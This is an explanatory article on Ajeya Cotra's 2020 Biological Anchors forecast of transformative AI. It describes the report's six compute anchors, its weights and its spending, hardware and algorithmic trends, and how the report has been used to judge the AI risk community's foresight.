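# The 2020 Biological Anchors Forecast as a Test of the AI Risk Community's Foresight

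## What the report forecast and why it is used as a test

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called the Bio Anchors report, is a long draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when somebody could first afford to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and her central estimate was about 2050. To guess how much computation the training would take, she used quantities from biology as anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime.

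Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate to guide its own spending, which mattered to the whole field. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, put the foundation's wealth at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and the foundation had since been betting on roughly those odds. In a May 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra said she had to find out whether anyone could make a convincing case for a probability in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years. If so, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI relative to other causes. It could also make more specific bets, since it could probably already tell which institutions would matter. Had she found no plausible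 story for the next 30 years, she said, slow investments such as work with high school students would have looked better, and the foundation would have talked much less about AI.

Cotra did the main work on the report between about May 2019 and July 2020, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 three months before she began and the much larger GPT-3 a month before she finished. She posted the draft on the discussion forum LessWrong on September 18, 2020. In the post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux, that there might be errors, and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view, so she asked people not to share the key graphics on social media.

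Most people remember the report for its estimates of a roughly 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% probability by about 2050. The year 2036 comes from Karnofsky's 2016 claim, which Cotra wanted to check.

Other sources give slightly different years for the same forecast. The model calculated when the computation for one suitable system would become affordable. Epoch AI, a research group that published an illustrated guide to the report in 2022, gives the model's output as about 47% before 2050 and 50% by 2052. Cotra listed reasons why the system itself might come later than the computation (missing data, regulation) or sooner (a cheaper route that nobody had modelled). She judged that these roughly cancelled and stated 2050, a round number that would not suggest too much precision. Alexander's 2022 review gives 2052, his 2026 retrospective gives 2053, and Karnofsky's 2021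 summary gives 2055. The figure for 2036 also varies. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites 18% as the report's best guess. These differences do not reflect revisions by Cotra, who first revised the forecast in 2022, when she moved her own 50% point to 2040.

### The terms of the forecast

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, or TAI. She defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. She told Filan that the economy now doubles about every 25 years, and that with TAI it would double every two and a half. Annual growth would rise from a little under 3% to about 32%, enough to multiply the economy by about a thousand in 25 years.

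The definition doesn't specify what form the software takes. Open Philanthropy chose it partly to avoid arguments about whether a machine has feelings, or whether one program or many specialised ones would do the work. Cotra considered it slightly broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as a program that can do everything a human can, equally well. She thought a "virtual human" that could do any remote job as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough for TAI, but that a system with gaps in its abilities might be enough too. To produce a numerical forecast from such a loose definition, she had to narrow it to a single trained system, a "transformative model", whose many copies would together have the required effect.

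People who retell the forecast often drop this definition. Alexander wrote of "human-level AI" in 2022 and of "AGI" in 2026. The substitution matters when judging whether the forecast was right, because a system could match people at most mental work for some years before growth rates reflected it.

In this literature, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the dates when some AI milestone might arrive, and the median is the date by which that person gives it a 50% chance of having arrived. Cotra's two headline figures imply a 15% chance that TAI arrives by 2036, a 35% chance that it arrives between then and 2050, and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. So a median of 2050 is not a prediction that TAI will arrive in 2050. Someone with this timeline would be only mildly surprised if TAI arrived by 2036, and not at all surprised if it arrived in 2070.

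A FLOP, a unit of computation, is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 2.5 times 4.1. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. A Japanese supercomputer that Alexander uses for scale can do 10^17 FLOP per second, so at full efficiency it would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to do that much computation.

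Training uses most of that computation. Karnofsky's 2021 summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a network learning to tell dogs from cats. The network starts in a random state, and in each round it guesses which animal a photo shows, learns the right answer, and adjusts its internal wiring a little. Training computation is the total for all those rounds. If each photo took a billion FLOP and the network worked through a million photos, the total would be 10^15 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of what GPT-3 took. A bigger network needs more computation per round, and a harder task usually needs more rounds or longer ones.

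Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less computation, and effective compute combines these gains with growth in the amount of computation used. If a laboratory buys three times as much computation as it had last year, and new algorithms reach last year's results with half the FLOP, its effective compute has risen sixfold. Cotra's forecast estimates the year in which a developer could first afford the computation that a transformative model would require. That requirement falls as algorithms improve, while the amount a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

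### How it became the reference forecast

The report had little competition. Cotra told Filan that the public forecasts she knew of came from a 1990s tradition, which she associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Those writers estimated the computing power of a brain, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected AGI once a machine of that power cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. This tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. In her view, they had left out the largest cost, which was finding the program that would make such a computer a mind. Her report was the first thorough public attempt to estimate that cost.

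She also thought opinion had split into two camps for no good reason. One camp believed that brain-sized computers were already cheap and AGI might come any day. The other believed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could never produce AGI, so AGI was perhaps 70 years off. An estimate that the search would be expensive, but not impossibly so, gave people a reason to spread their probability over the decades in between.

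The choice to measure computation also helped, because FLOP at least have a definition. The obvious alternative was to extrapolate from what AI could do in past decades, but Cotra found that nobody agreed on how to measure that. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and so had a thousand years to go, and others argue that it had solved vision, hearing and language and so had only a couple of years to go. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, similarly argues that AI forecasters in this period lacked a natural metric like the temperature that climate researchers use.

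The report spread mainly through summaries. The main document was 169 pages by Alexander's count, and more than 200 with its appendices according to Epoch AI, which assumed in its guide to the report that few people had read all of it. Epoch AI also reported anecdotally that people working on AI governance were already using the results, and thought the report had likely had a major influence on many AI safety researchers. Karnofsky called the report the forecast he found most informative, but he cautioned that it needed many uncertain assumptions and said he trusted it less than climate modelling, which large numbers of experts have worked on for decades.

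Even people who disagreed with the report's 2050 date used the report, which is probably the best evidence of its standing. They saw the framework as its lasting contribution and the date as the result of one set of inputs. Cotra had published a spreadsheet and code with the text, so readers could change an input and see how the answer changed. At Cotra's *AMA*, an online question session in early 2021, one participant said that whenever people asked about timelines the reply was "It's like Ajeya's, except...". A reviewer whose comment appears under *Draft report on AI timelines* called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to a climate model, but also argued that the computation requirement should be substantially lower.

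### The argument from track record

The AI risk community is a loose group of researchers, funders and writers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of them have ties to LessWrong or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Nobody can yet check whether they are right about the catastrophe, but they have also made claims about how fast AI would improve, and some of those claims can now be checked. It has become common to argue that the community foresaw this progress better than others did, so others should take its warnings about the danger more seriously.

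Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, gives a personal version of it. Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, heard a great deal about AI, and wrote an article for Vox worrying that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a useful movement. One of his reasons was that if the matter were serious, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would surely be preparing for it. He now thinks that those institutions were poor predictors, that even most computer scientists did not expect deep learning to scale as far as it has, and that the people he met in 2015 deserve much more trust than he gave them. He admits that this is a blunt rule for a group with a lot of internal disagreement. (He also now works for Open Philanthropy, under its new name, so he is not a neutral witness.)

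His examples of good forecasting are mostly recent. He praises the predictions for 2025 that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024, whose main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the actual figure was on track for $650–700 billion. Forecasting one or two years ahead is easier than forecasting decades ahead, and the case made in 2015 or 2020 for worrying about AI depended on long-range forecasts. The Bio Anchors report is a natural test of the community's long-range forecasting because it is written, dated and numerical, its author worked for the community's largest funder, and anyone can compare its inputs with what happened afterwards.

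A defender of the community can point first to the report's confidence in existing methods. Cotra's model gave about an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough to produce a transformative model, given far more computation and data, but not an astronomical amount. Many people at the time expected deep learning to stall soon. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, credits the report with getting scaling right and predicting the present AI boom, and finds that events mostly favoured its assumptions over those of its critics. The defender can add that a funder who believed there was a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had good reason to start work on AI risk in 2020.

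The case against the community's foresight starts with the report's median forecast. In the same retrospective, Alexander calls Cotra's conclusion about twenty years too late. He observes that current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates now come mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail, the opposite of what Cotra assumed. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median forecast. If the community's most careful attempt at a timeline was off by that much, an outsider can reasonably ask how far to trust its other careful estimates, including those of catastrophe.

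Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a harsher version of the complaint from within the AI risk community. He has written about AI risk since the early 2000s and expects a worse outcome than most of his colleagues do. He charges that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had bad timelines and bad estimates of the chance of ruin. In a passage that ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Ajeya Cotra* reproduces, he writes that these "invalidly arrived-at beliefs were in control of funding" and crowded out saner ones. His main example is the Bio Anchors report, with its median 30 years away. In his view, the late date counts against the funders and in favour of the people who were more alarmed.

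Both complaints start from the forecast's late date, but they lead to different conclusions about whom to trust. A forecast that erred by being too late does little to support someone who in 2020 expected TAI in 2100 or never. None of this settles the last step of the argument, that progress leads to danger, because a forecaster could predict exactly how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether people will be able to control it.

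## Estimating the computation a transformative model would need

For forecasters in the 1990s, estimating the computing power of a brain was nearly the whole task. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used that estimate as the first input to a longer calculation. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020, given two to five years of work on applying them. She derived a probability distribution over the answer from each of six anchors, then combined the distributions, weighting each by how plausible she found its anchor.

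### From the brain to an artificial network

Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation came from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith wrote in Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes* that the foundation cared about the question because the hardware that trains a system is related to the hardware that runs it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the core of the reasoning is that a brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is roughly equivalent to one FLOP. Cotra took 10^15 FLOP per second as her central value.

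Cotra then had to guess how a human-designed network would compare with an evolved brain. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, had found that human inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. But AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, ran on about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra thought it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee. A transformative model could also do without many skills that our ancestors needed to survive. Weighing all this by judgement, she assumed the model would run on ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per second, and widened the standard deviation by two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

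A second here means a "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which is three or four words when reading. Epoch AI explains that a model that uses 1,000 times the brain's computation per second but also reads 1,000 times as fast uses no more computation per subjective second than a brain does.

Cotra estimated the model's size from its speed, using the amount of computation existing networks do per parameter (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input it processes. She guessed that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per subjective second, since synapses fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak and read a few words a second, and human reactions take between a tenth and a quarter of a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000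 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She expected developers to prefer fewer parameters, because smaller networks need less data, and chose a central value of 3 × 10^14, which is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain and more than a thousand times the size of GPT-3.

### Effective horizon length

Training makes small changes to a model's parameters and depends on feedback about whether each change helped. Cotra defined effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell with a given level of confidence whether a change improved or worsened its performance. She measured it in subjective seconds. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, so its horizon is very short. For a model learning to run a company,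 distinguishing a good change from a bad one might take months of experience.

The horizon can be much shorter than the task. Karnofsky gives the example of an essay, which a model can write by repeatedly adding a good next sentence. A model that has had a million tries at writing the next sentence may not need a million tries at writing whole essays.

For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra calculated training computation with this formula:

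Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and P is the number of parameters. The remaining term, K × P^α, is the number of data points, each one horizon long. Theoretical work suggested that data should grow in proportion to parameters (α = 1), while the experiments Cotra consulted gave values of α between 0.37 and 1.39. She chose a median of 0.8, with a lot of uncertainty. She set K at 1,700 in one of the report's examples.

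For a model with P = 3 × 10^14 parameters, P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. If the horizon is 32 seconds, each data point takes 32 × 10^16 FLOP, and the whole training run requires about 2 × 10^32. If the horizon is one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, each data point takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-3, and the total is 2 × 10^38. The model and the number of data points are the same in both cases, so the millionfold difference comes entirely from the longer horizon.

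Cotra's own medians for anchors centred on these two horizons are about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. She worked with whole distributions instead of multiplying central values, so her results need not match this arithmetic, but the 20-fold gap for the short horizon shows how rough the figures are.

In the formula, training data is proportional to the horizon. Cotra defended this by imagining a video game with a blank screen inserted after every frame, and predicted that training a model to play it would take twice as much computation as the original. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, later tested the relationship by training networks to label handwritten digits. They varied the horizon from 1 to 256 steps by changing how far ahead the algorithm counted rewards when evaluating an action. The number of samples needed for 99% accuracy was roughly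 a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, so at long horizons, doubling the horizon nearly doubles the data. The fit was worse at short horizons and for larger models. The task was also much simpler than those a transformative model would perform, since each digit was independent of the last and the network never had to explore.

Hilton and colleagues also found that a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on the digits, and differences in horizon are a plausible explanation. But an Epoch AI researcher tentatively concluded in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that the hypothesis cannot give practical estimates for transformative AI, because horizons are hard to measure and developers can save computation, for example by starting a model on easier tasks.

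### Short, medium and long horizons

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, so she divided the range into three anchors, each covering three orders of magnitude. The short-horizon anchor runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium-horizon anchor from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks, and the long-horizon anchor from 1.7 weeks to 32 years. She treated every factor of ten within an anchor as equally likely. The median training requirements for the three anchors are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, respectively.

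Each of the three distributions is wide, mainly because a larger model needs both more computation per data point and more data points. Cotra allowed for the model's size to be wrong by about three orders of magnitude in either direction. She assumed that the number of data points grows with model size raised to the power of 0.8, so an error that large changes the training computation by more than five orders of magnitude.

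The argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. AlphaStar played 400,000 years' worth of StarCraft, while human professionals train for a few years. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that researchers probably could not write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. They would have to train a model to learn efficiently, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution had apparently done this for animals, and each test of whether one way of learning was better than another took about a generation, often months or years. She took that as the default horizon for meta-learning.

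The same assumptions let Cotra explain why nobody had built a model that learned an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Training a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with a horizon of one hour, would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, which no company had much reason to spend on a demonstration.

Cotra also described many ways of getting by with shorter horizons:

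- People can reward a model immediately for behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning, combine many of them into a complex decision, and then train on the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, used essentially this method.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. A model that has worked out the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it has seen.
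- Strength at short-horizon skills may compensate for weakness elsewhere. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot beat people at a game lasting about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about two, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

She expected methods like these to be more effective by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She acknowledged that her model did not make short horizons more probable over time, as a more accurate one would have.

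Cotra thought that even with short horizons, AI could take over or speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people did, including customer service and routine coding. For customer service, she proposed training a language model on internet text, fine-tuning it on call transcripts, and improving it with human ratings. OpenAI used much the same sequence to make ChatGPT two years later.

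A transformative task would probably require skills with different horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. If skills with a one-year horizon needed 1% of the training data, the overall horizon would be at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days, which is within the range of the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra also tried a rule that gives a fixed share of the data to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She began the project inclined to think long-horizon skills would account for most of the training computation and finished it very uncertain.

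She gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20%, the medium 30% and the long 15%. She thought the medium horizon was most likely because the various shortcuts could more easily cut a horizon of months by a factor of several hundred than by several hundred thousand. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found this treatment of tasks the most contentious part of the analysis, and some believed the most important tasks were closer to the short-horizon end of the range.

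### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

The lifetime anchor compares training a model to a person growing up. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity, and at 10^15 FLOP per second the brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. This is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27, partly because networks need far more data than people do and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Christiano had also found that inventions cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts, and Cotra thought training a model was more like manufacturing an invention than running it. She gave this adjustment a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, with the longer tail towards higher requirements.

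Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% because, if it were right, there was a large chance that somebody could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, which many companies could have afforded.

For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the model's running speed at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but gave it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, which are far fewer than all possible large brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. Such a model needs few data points, but she assumed each would last between 1 and 32 years, so the median estimate was still 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The distribution is narrower than those for the neural-network anchors, mainly because the size of the genome is known.

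Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design so compact a model, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with a hundred at most in ordinary networks. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicated how much of an ordinary network's training must have a long horizon. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the cost, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games would have cost two or three million dollars, and attempts at this kind of learning had not succeeded. She gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%.

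The evolution anchor counts all the computation that animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. Because most of those animals had tiny nervous systems, Cotra took the nematode, a small worm, as her typical ancestor. She assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time and that each performed 10^4 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. She centred the distribution on 10^41 FLOP and again gave it a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, this time with the longer tail towards lower requirements.

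Cotra had good reasons to lower her median estimate. Evolution used far larger populations than an efficient search would need, and an animal's survival was a noisy signal of how well its brain worked. She left the median alone, partly to compensate for omissions such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals, and she admitted that this was a fudge. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. Karnofsky regards the anchor as very conservative, since machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection did.

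### The combined distribution

Some of these distributions gave considerable probability to amounts of computation that companies had already used or could easily have bought. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train, and Cotra assumed that companies would have spent much more if they had expected large profits. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to about zero, applied a reduction between 10^23 and 10^27 that shrank as the requirement grew, and made no reduction above 10^27. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, raising its median to 10^28 FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. The other anchors lost less than 5% each.

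The combined distribution is a weighted average of the anchors' distributions. The probability that a given amount of computation would be enough is the sum of the probabilities under each anchor, each multiplied by that anchor's weight.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
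| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the combined median should be near 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, that much computation would have cost several thousand times the world's annual output. The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the combined distribution spans more than 18, from about 10^23 FLOP to beyond 10^41. The distribution applies only to the algorithms of 2020, and the requirement falls in later years as algorithms improve.

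The weights are the most subjective part of the calculation. Cotra used the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and estimated an 80% chance that this much computation or less would be enough, though she could see how someone else might say one in three. She was more confident that the evolution anchor's computation would be enough. It could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, with far more training data than existing trends implied. She pointed out that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do much more than the jellyfish-like creatures that first had neurons.

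The remaining 10% is her probability that even this would not be enough, and that none of the six anchors would prove correct in any form. She thought 25% was defensible, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more. The anchors cannot be used to estimate the computation needed in that case. When she turned the requirement into dates, she assumed that this case meant no transformative AI this century.

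## Turning that requirement into dates and probabilities

In 2020 nobody could come close to paying for a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the rough median of Cotra's combined distribution. Her model estimates when someone could by projecting three trends: spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. She spent less time estimating these than the anchors. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, collects Cotra's reasoning on each trend. Epoch AI explains that the forecasts run from 2025 to 2100 because Cotra expected a burst of growth before 2025 and slower growth afterwards.

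### Spending on the largest training run

The most expensive published training run by 2020 was AlphaStar's, at about $1 million. Cotra guessed that companies had already spent $2–8 million on unpublished models. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, and she assumed a $1 billion run in 2025. Going from $1 million to $1 billion in five years means doubling spending every six months, which she considered consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google.

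This was a bold assumption. Her figures cover only the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments. If the whole project cost ten times as much as the final run, a $1 billion run would be part of a $10 billion project, or about 40% of what Google then spent on research and development in a year.

For the years after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it thought a transformative model was within reach. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion or more in cash and had market values close to $1 trillion, and she thought they could borrow 10–50% of that value. She concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project, of which about $100 billion would pay for the final run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires a doubling roughly every two years. (Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the model's setting.)

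She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which would have been about $200 billion for the United States in 2020, and assumed that this GDP would grow by 3% a year. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. She supposed that a country might spend 1% of GDP a year for five years on transformative AI, and that the final training run would take a fifth of the total.

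### The price of computation

Cotra started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025.

The 2.5-year halving time was a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster earlier one. Between 2008 and 2018 the price of computation had fallen more slowly, perhaps because chipmakers were running into diminishing returns. But the faster trend before 2008 had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware, so Cotra didn't want to assume the slower rate would last for the rest of the century. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's A100 chip, new in 2020, improved on its predecessor enough to suggest a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years.

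The cap was 10^24 FLOP per dollar, about two million times the 2025 value. Cotra could identify the source of only a small part of this improvement. Chips that moved data more efficiently might cut costs by a factor of three, and less precise arithmetic by another factor of two. The rest would have to come from unforeseen improvements to silicon or from new kinds of hardware, such as optical computers. She found the forecast plausible until about 2040 and murky after that. Of all her estimates, she thought this one was the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because the semiconductor industry publishes detailed forecasts and she had neither read them nor interviewed any hardware experts.

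### Algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress," one of the model's four main components. The full passage, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten, shows how few studies she had to work from.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on programs that classify images. In 2012 a network called AlexNet had set a new standard on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown took six leading models from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched AlexNet's performance, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which meant the computation required had halved about every 16 months. They also found that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months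 between 1996 and 2017.

Cotra knew of one other systematic study, a 2013 paper by Katja Grace covering six fields, most of them outside machine learning. She did not examine it closely, but Christiano, who knew the results, told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then assumed slower progress than these studies had measured, for two reasons:

- Image classification has a simple benchmark, so large groups of researchers can work directly on reducing its cost. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because none existed. Its cost would fall only as a side effect of work on other problems.
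- A transformative model might need several separate abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement. Halving the total cost could require progress on all of them.

She said that readers might reasonably slow the rate by a different amount, and that some would prefer to speed it up. Her final values differed by anchor:

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction by 2100 |
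|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times |

Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model needed little computation even with the algorithms of 2020, those algorithms must already be fairly good and would be harder to improve. She therefore assumed the slowest algorithmic progress for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. This had a large effect on the early part of the forecast, because most of the probability of an early date came from those two anchors. At her assumed prices and budgets, a developer in 2030 could afford about 10^28 FLOP, which is around the median for the lifetime anchor, a thousandth of the median for the short-horizon anchor, and even further below the medians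 for the others.

She treated breakthroughs separately from this steady improvement. The 10% probability that none of the anchors would be enough falls to 3% by 2100, as discoveries make transformative AI feasible in some of those cases.

### The calculation

In any year t, a developer can afford S(t) × D(t) FLOP, where S is spending on the largest run and D is the number of FLOP per dollar. Algorithmic progress divides the 2020 requirement, R, by a factor A(t). The training run becomes affordable when

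S(t) × D(t) ≥ R / A(t)

The model uses a single value for spending and a single value for price in each year, while R is a probability distribution. For each anchor, the model calculates the share of the distribution that satisfies the inequality. The probability for that year is the weighted average of those shares.

If all three trends continued at constant rates, the date would follow from one division:

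years = (gap in orders of magnitude) / log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

Astral Codex Ten describes the gap as 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance between GPT-3's training run and the medium-horizon anchor, and gives Cotra's assumed growth as 3.6 times a year. That is 0.556 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap that size in 2020 would take about 22 years to close, until about 2042.

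That illustration leaves out the caps and the changes in growth rates. Under Cotra's inputs, effective compute grows six- or sevenfold a year until 2025, while spending rises rapidly, and 2.3 to 2.6 times a year after that. A calculation that starts in 2025 is closer to her model. In that year, $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about one 75-millionth of the medium-horizon anchor's median. Growth of 2.6 times a year would close that gap in about 19 years, around 2044. But by then spending on one run would have passed $700 billion, above the cap of 1% of American GDP, which would be little more than $400 billion. Algorithms would also have made most of the thousandfold improvement the model allows. The model slows each trend as it approaches its cap, which largely explains why its median falls in the 2050s.

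### The resulting distribution

| Year | Probability that the training run is affordable |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% |
| 2031 | 9% |
| 2032 | 11% |
| 2050 | 46% |
| 2052 | 50% |
| 2100 | 78% |

The most likely individual years are 2038 to 2045, each with a probability slightly above 2%. The cumulative probability rises by 35 percentage points in the 18 years from 2032 to 2050, but by only 32 points in the following 50 years. It rises more slowly after 2050 because spending can then grow no faster than GDP and the easier algorithmic gains have already been made. In the remaining 22% of cases, nobody can afford the training run this century.

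Cotra's rounded personal figures, 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, are close to this output. Her probability for 2036 was slightly lower than the model's best guess of about 18%, while her probability for the middle of the century was slightly higher than the model's. In 2022 she recalled that the rounded figures had roughly matched her overall view, since other ways of thinking about timelines did little to change it, though her probabilities had fluctuated quite a lot.

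She also ran the model with inputs at the edges of what she found reasonable. The aggressive version had a median of 2040 and the conservative version a median of 2080. In the aggressive version, she gave the lifetime and short-horizon anchors a combined weight of 50%, twice their weight in her best guess. The conservative version assumed, among other things, that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $300 million. These dates were the earliest and latest medians she considered plausible, not the limits of what could happen, and each came with a wide distribution.

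Hadshar later tested how much the three trends mattered by themselves, keeping Cotra's anchors and weights but replacing her trends with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The probability for 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the implied median moved to around 2090. The largest part of the difference came from spending, which the superforecasters expected to grow much more slowly, doubling every 8.4 years. Their forecasts did, however, imply faster algorithmic progress than Cotra's.

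### Affordability and arrival

All these probabilities concern when the computation becomes affordable, which Cotra told Filan she used as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI could arrive later, because a developer also has to assemble the data, build environments for the model to practise in, and collect human feedback. The trained model has to be reliable enough for people to use. Research could also stall because of regulation, a global catastrophe or investors losing interest. Karnofsky added on his blog, Cold Takes, that some tasks may not be learnable by trial and error, however much of it a developer can afford.

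But a single enormous model with a balanced, human-like set of abilities is also an unusually expensive route to transformative AI. A collection of specialised systems, or one system that was far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, might have the same effect on the economy for less money. A new idea from neuroscience might reduce the amount of trial and error needed. For reasons like these, Epoch AI suggests reading the model's dates as a soft upper bound.

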